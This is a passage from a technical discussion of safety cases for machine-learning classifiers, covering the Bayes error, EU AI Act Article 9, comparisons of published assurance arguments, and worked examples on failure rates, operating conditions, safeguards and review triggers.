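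The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as of 27 July 2026). They must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand.

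"Technically feasible" does not mention cost, so it may require more than ALARP does, although the article also refers to "an appropriate balance" between measures. A high Bayes error can show that a lower error rate is not feasible with the present inputs, but the provider might still be able to reduce the risk of the whole system by changing the sensors or the way people use it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It deferred the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, so developers should check whether and from when Article 9 covers their system.

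### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The table sets out the argument with one row for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | What the reviewer should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below the bound | A held-out test | Test cases leaked into training or do not match the operating conditions | New cases collected after training, and a comparison of their mix with site records |
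| Part of it is irreducible | A lower bound from a validated estimator, supported by relabelled cases | Another model has an error rate below the bound, or the estimate used different images | The low end of the range, the assumption behind it, and an outside attempt to beat it |
| Further reduction is not reasonably practicable | A list of options with their costs and expected benefits | The list covers only changes to the model, or prices have fallen | Options that change the sensors, the site and the permitted uses |
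| The remaining risk is acceptable | A comparison with a criterion set before testing | The average hides a dangerous condition, or the developer chose the criterion after seeing the results | Separate results for each operating condition and each kind of error |

Separating the claims shows which of them a defeater undermines. Suppose an outside team builds a model with a true error rate of 2.0% on the same images. The claim that 2.6 percentage points are irreducible is then false, and the developer must reconsider whether further reduction is practicable. The upper bound on the original model's failure rate still holds.

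Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use an existing method to look for doubt in the context, the evidence and the inference. For the claim about irreducible error, a reviewer might ask whether the estimate was made with the same camera that the deployed system uses (context), whether the estimator is accurate (evidence), and whether an irreducible error of 2.6% shows that retraining is not worthwhile (inference).

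Burton and Herd also point out that statistical confidence covers only part of the uncertainty. A confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but not whether the evidence is relevant or whether the developer has understood how the environment works. Similarly, a range of 2.6% to 4.1% for the Bayes error does not account for the possibility that similar images have very different hazard probabilities.

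Changing the requirement can sometimes remove a doubt. For example, Burton and Herd note that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. This could also lower the Bayes error, because the classifier would no longer have to distinguish a person from a mannequin.

### Published safety arguments

The argument by Zhao and colleagues uses the Bayes error more than the other published arguments compared here. They hold that development should aim to reduce estimation and approximation error to zero. If it succeeds, the model's failure probability equals the Bayes error, so confidence about the Bayes error also applies to the model. They then update this confidence with operating data using conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial belief about the failure probability and assumes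 the worst about whatever that belief leaves unspecified.

For example, suppose a developer is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and the requirement is 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the belief is right and just above 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure is about 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one. If all 3,000 tests pass, the developer can therefore be about 99.3% confident of meeting the requirement. If the developer had started at 50% confidence, the same tests would have raised it to only 94%.

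Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to turn most development activities into such an initial number. To support the belief that the reducible errors are zero, they cite research on finding the best possible fit to the training data. But a perfect fit does not guarantee correct outputs on new cases. Their worked example uses formal verification to prove that the model's output stays the same throughout a small region around each tested input. They assume that the correct label also stays the same within each region, which cannot hold where classes overlap. They do not estimate the Bayes error numerically.

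Bensalem and colleagues use the same three-part split, but their proposed guarantee does not depend on it. They would guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the system's error is below a chosen limit. To achieve this, they run the model alongside a monitor that groups past inputs into boxes and records whether the model was right on each input. The monitor accepts a new input if it falls in a reliable box and rejects it if it falls in an unreliable one. The final step, which they leave to future work, is to combine the error within boxes with the chance that a new input falls in a reliable box.

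Irreducible error would still affect such a monitor. If every input in a box has a 20% chance of carrying the less likely label, the model's error rate there cannot fall below 20%, no matter how much data the developer collects. The monitor would have to reject the whole box to guarantee a lower error rate. Bensalem and colleagues note that rejecting everything makes the model safe but useless.

Günther and Liggesmeyer say they want reliable values for reducible and irreducible uncertainty, but they calculate an upper bound on the total failure rate. Their method assumes that the classifier's scores follow a normal distribution. In one simulation with 200 test cases of the relevant class, the observed failure rate was 3% and their bound was 7.3%. A simple count of six failures in 200 gives a 95% upper limit of about 6%, so assuming a normal distribution did not produce a tighter bound in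 this case.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a component's performance separately for each operating condition. They do not mention the Bayes error.

| Argument | Role of the Bayes error | Main result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A source of initial confidence, without a number | Confidence in a failure probability | Little guidance on how to set the initial confidence |
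| Bensalem and colleagues | Named in the split, but absent from the guarantee | A proposed error limit for a monitored model | The final guarantee is future work |
| Burton and Herd | Not part of the argument | A way to find weak points in a safety argument | No single figure for overall confidence |
| Günther and Liggesmeyer | Irreducible uncertainty is mentioned as a motive | An upper bound on total failures | Scores must be normally distributed |
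| Herd and colleagues | None | A success rate for each condition | Rare and unlisted conditions |

A safety case does not need the Bayes error if it only has to show that failures are rare enough. The Bayes error becomes useful when the system misses its target and the developer has to choose a remedy.

### Averages that hide a dangerous condition

Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on road images and counted how many of the people in them it found.

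| Condition | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure is precise because it rests on almost 25,000 people, but it is far too high for fog. The CUBICS method keeps a separate estimate for each condition and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk is therefore 6/24, or 25%. If the system is only 80% sure it is raining, CUBICS assigns 0.8 of a failure to rain and 0.2 to dry weather.

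Herd and colleagues say the result for fog could justify either restricting use in fog or collecting more data there. The evidence is already strong enough for a restriction. If the 22 people were independent cases, a 95% interval for the share found would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%. Several people may have appeared in the same image, which would widen the interval, but a developer should still keep the vehicle out of fog without waiting for more data.

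The counts do not show whether the 17 misses were avoidable. The fog may have hidden the people completely, or the detector may have been trained on too few foggy images. Relabelling the images would help in choosing between retraining the detector and using a different sensor, although 22 cases are too few for a useful estimate of the Bayes error.

Separate estimates have weaknesses too. If someone mislabelled 1% of the clear daytime cases as foggy, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 51%. The number of conditions also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall estimate cannot account for conditions that nobody has listed.

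A reviewer should ask for results in the conditions most likely to cause harm, even if those conditions are rare. The AI Act supports this, because the European Commission's text requires the risk from each hazard to be acceptable and requires consideration of people under 18 and other vulnerable groups.

### A worked case: 500 failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a warehouse classifier fails on 500 of 10,000 independent test cases. The 95% interval for its true error rate is 4.6% to 5.4%. Estimators that performed well on similar artificial data and on real data with added noise put the Bayes error between 2.6% and 4.1%.

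The excess error is smallest if the model's error rate is at the bottom of its range and the Bayes error is at the top: 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 percentage points. It is largest in the opposite case: 5.4 − 2.6 = 2.8 points. If each range has 95% confidence, at least 90% confidence remains that both are right. The strongest claim this evidence permits is:

> On images from the current camera and the recorded mix of cases, the model's error rate is between 4.6% and 5.4%. If similar images have similar hazard probabilities, no classifier could have an error rate below 2.6% on these images. The best possible classifier would remove between 0.5 and 2.8 percentage points of the current error.

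A developer might be tempted to write this instead:

> About 4% of the failures are irreducible. The model has therefore reached its practical limit, and the remaining risk is acceptable.

This version confuses a share of cases with a share of failures. The Bayes error is 2.6% to 4.1% of all cases, or 48% to 89% of the model's error rate. The claim also uses the top of the range, omits the camera and the mix of cases, and offers no evidence about cost or harm.

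What the developer should do next depends on the requirement.

| Required error rate | What the ranges show | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | The model meets the requirement | Show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4.5% | The model fails, but a better one could pass | Retrain the model or change its architecture |
| 3% | The model fails, and the limit could be on either side of 3% | Retrain the model and test a second sensor at the same time |
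| 2% | No classifier could pass with these images | Change the inputs or the use, or do not deploy |

Suppose 200 of the test cases came from a cold store, where the model failed on 80, and the other 9,800 came from the main hall, where it failed on 420. The error rate is 40% in the cold store and 4.3% in the main hall. Keeping the vehicle out of the cold store would protect the people there, but it would not quite establish that the model meets a 4.5% requirement, because the 95% interval for the main hall alone is 3.9% to 4.7%, which extends above the limit. The Bayes error range of 2.6% to 4.1% would also no longer apply, because the population would have changed.

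Relabelling and trials with other equipment help to choose the remedy.

| Finding | Action | What to check before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Most failures are clear from the image | Retrain | Failures on new cases, including new mistakes |
| Another sensor resolves the ambiguous cases | Add the sensor | The combined system, with a new estimate of the limit |
| The system can recognise ambiguous cases in time | Abstain, then stop or call a person | How often it abstains, and what happens afterwards |
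| Failures cluster in a condition that operators can exclude | Restrict use | Whether the vehicle really stays out |
| Some failures remain, but another device can prevent the harm | Add an independent safeguard | How often both fail together |
| No combination meets the acceptance criterion | Do not deploy | Whether a new design would justify another review |

These actions can be combined. Burton and Herd describe relaxing the requirement on a model when the rest of the system can compensate, for example through a second method of perception. The developer then has to show that the whole system meets the original safety goal.

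### A target of one failure in 10,000

If the requirement is one failure in 10,000 cases, the present camera cannot meet it alone, because the lower bound of 2.6% is 260 times the allowed rate. Suppose the developer adds a second sensor and retrains the model, and the new system fails once in 30,000 test cases. The observed rate is one-third of the target, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.6 failures in 10,000. The developer would need about 47,000 cases with at most one failure, or 30,000 with none, to show that the system meets the target.

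Estimates of the Bayes error are too coarse at this level. In the simulations by Wheat and colleagues, the best estimators had 95% error ranges about 2.5 percentage points wide in the easiest settings, which is 250 times the target. Repeated labels have a similar problem. If two annotators each make a careless mistake on one recording in 1,000, they will disagree on about 0.2% of recordings even when every recording is clear. Half of that rate, 0.1%, would be a false lower bound ten times the target.

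The strongest claim the developer can make is therefore that the failure rate is below 1.6 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. An estimated Bayes error of 0.1% does not justify calling the one failure irreducible. The system's own error rate is well below 0.1%, so the estimate must be wrong. The developer should investigate the failure as a possible defect.

An independent safeguard, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, may be a more practical way to reach the target than further work on the classifier. If the classifier and the safeguard each fail independently in 1% of cases, both fail in one case in 10,000. But failures often share a cause. Suppose steam fills the aisle in 1% of cases, and each of two optical devices has a 50% chance of failing in it. If each device still fails in 1% of cases overall, both fail in about 25 cases in 10,000.

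Zhao and colleagues describe this dependence as an open problem when engineers divide a reliability requirement between two channels. A safeguard based on a second camera may share much of the first camera's irreducible error. A bumper that detects contact would not depend on the image, but it could have other faults and would have to stop the vehicle before the contact caused injury. The developer should test both devices together in the most difficult conditions instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

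### Incentives to call defects irreducible

A developer benefits from calling a failure irreducible, because it can then avoid paying for a repair, delaying a release and taking some of the blame. The AI Act could add another incentive. According to the European Commission's text, Article 9 concerns only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information, so a developer might argue that the article doesn't cover an irreducible error.

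The mistake in this argument is to treat the model as the whole system. Adding a second camera or lowering the speed changes the design, and a warning to operators is technical information. If any of these could reasonably reduce the risk, the article still covers the risk, even when no classifier could reduce the error.

Using the lower end of the Bayes error range helps counter these incentives because it gives the developer a reason to collect better evidence. In the worked case, raising the lower end from 2.6% to 3.5% would cut the potentially fixable error from 2.8 percentage points to 1.9.

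Someone outside the development team should also draw the sample of failures and manage the relabelling. The reviewer could give the images to a second team and offer a reward for a model that beats the lower bound. Any sudden rise in the share of failures called irreducible shortly before a deadline should be explained.

### When to reopen the argument

An irreducibility claim can become wrong while the system stays the same. Each of the following should trigger a review:

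- **A better model appears.** Its error rate on new cases may be below the claimed lower bound.
- **A new sensor or a lower price becomes available.** The Bayes error for the old inputs is unchanged, but further reduction may now be reasonably practicable.
- **The operating conditions change.** The vehicle might move to a new building, or more people might start using the aisles.
- **The inputs or labels change.** A software update might compress images more heavily, or the developer might revise the labelling rule.
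- **An unlisted kind of failure occurs.** The developer has to add the condition to the argument and check whether similar ones are missing.
- **Someone finds a fault in the evidence.** Examples include leaked test cases, wrong labels and an estimator that fails on newer artificial data.

The developer should set numerical triggers before the system enters service. In the worked example, staff might check 1,000 randomly chosen cases each month. If the true error rate is still 5.4%, more than 70 failures would occur by chance in only about 1% of months, so a count above 70 should start an investigation.

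Recent failure rates should be reported separately, because a long-run average can hide a change. Suppose the original test had 500 failures in 10,000 cases and the latest month has 100 in 1,000. The combined rate is 5.5%, close to the original 5%, although the latest month's rate is 10%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this weakness because it gives old and new observations equal weight.

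Burton and Herd recommend repeating the safety process whenever operation reveals something new, including when good results might justify looser restrictions. If new evidence contradicts the safety argument, the operator may have to withdraw the system or restrict its use until the developer can make a convincing argument again.
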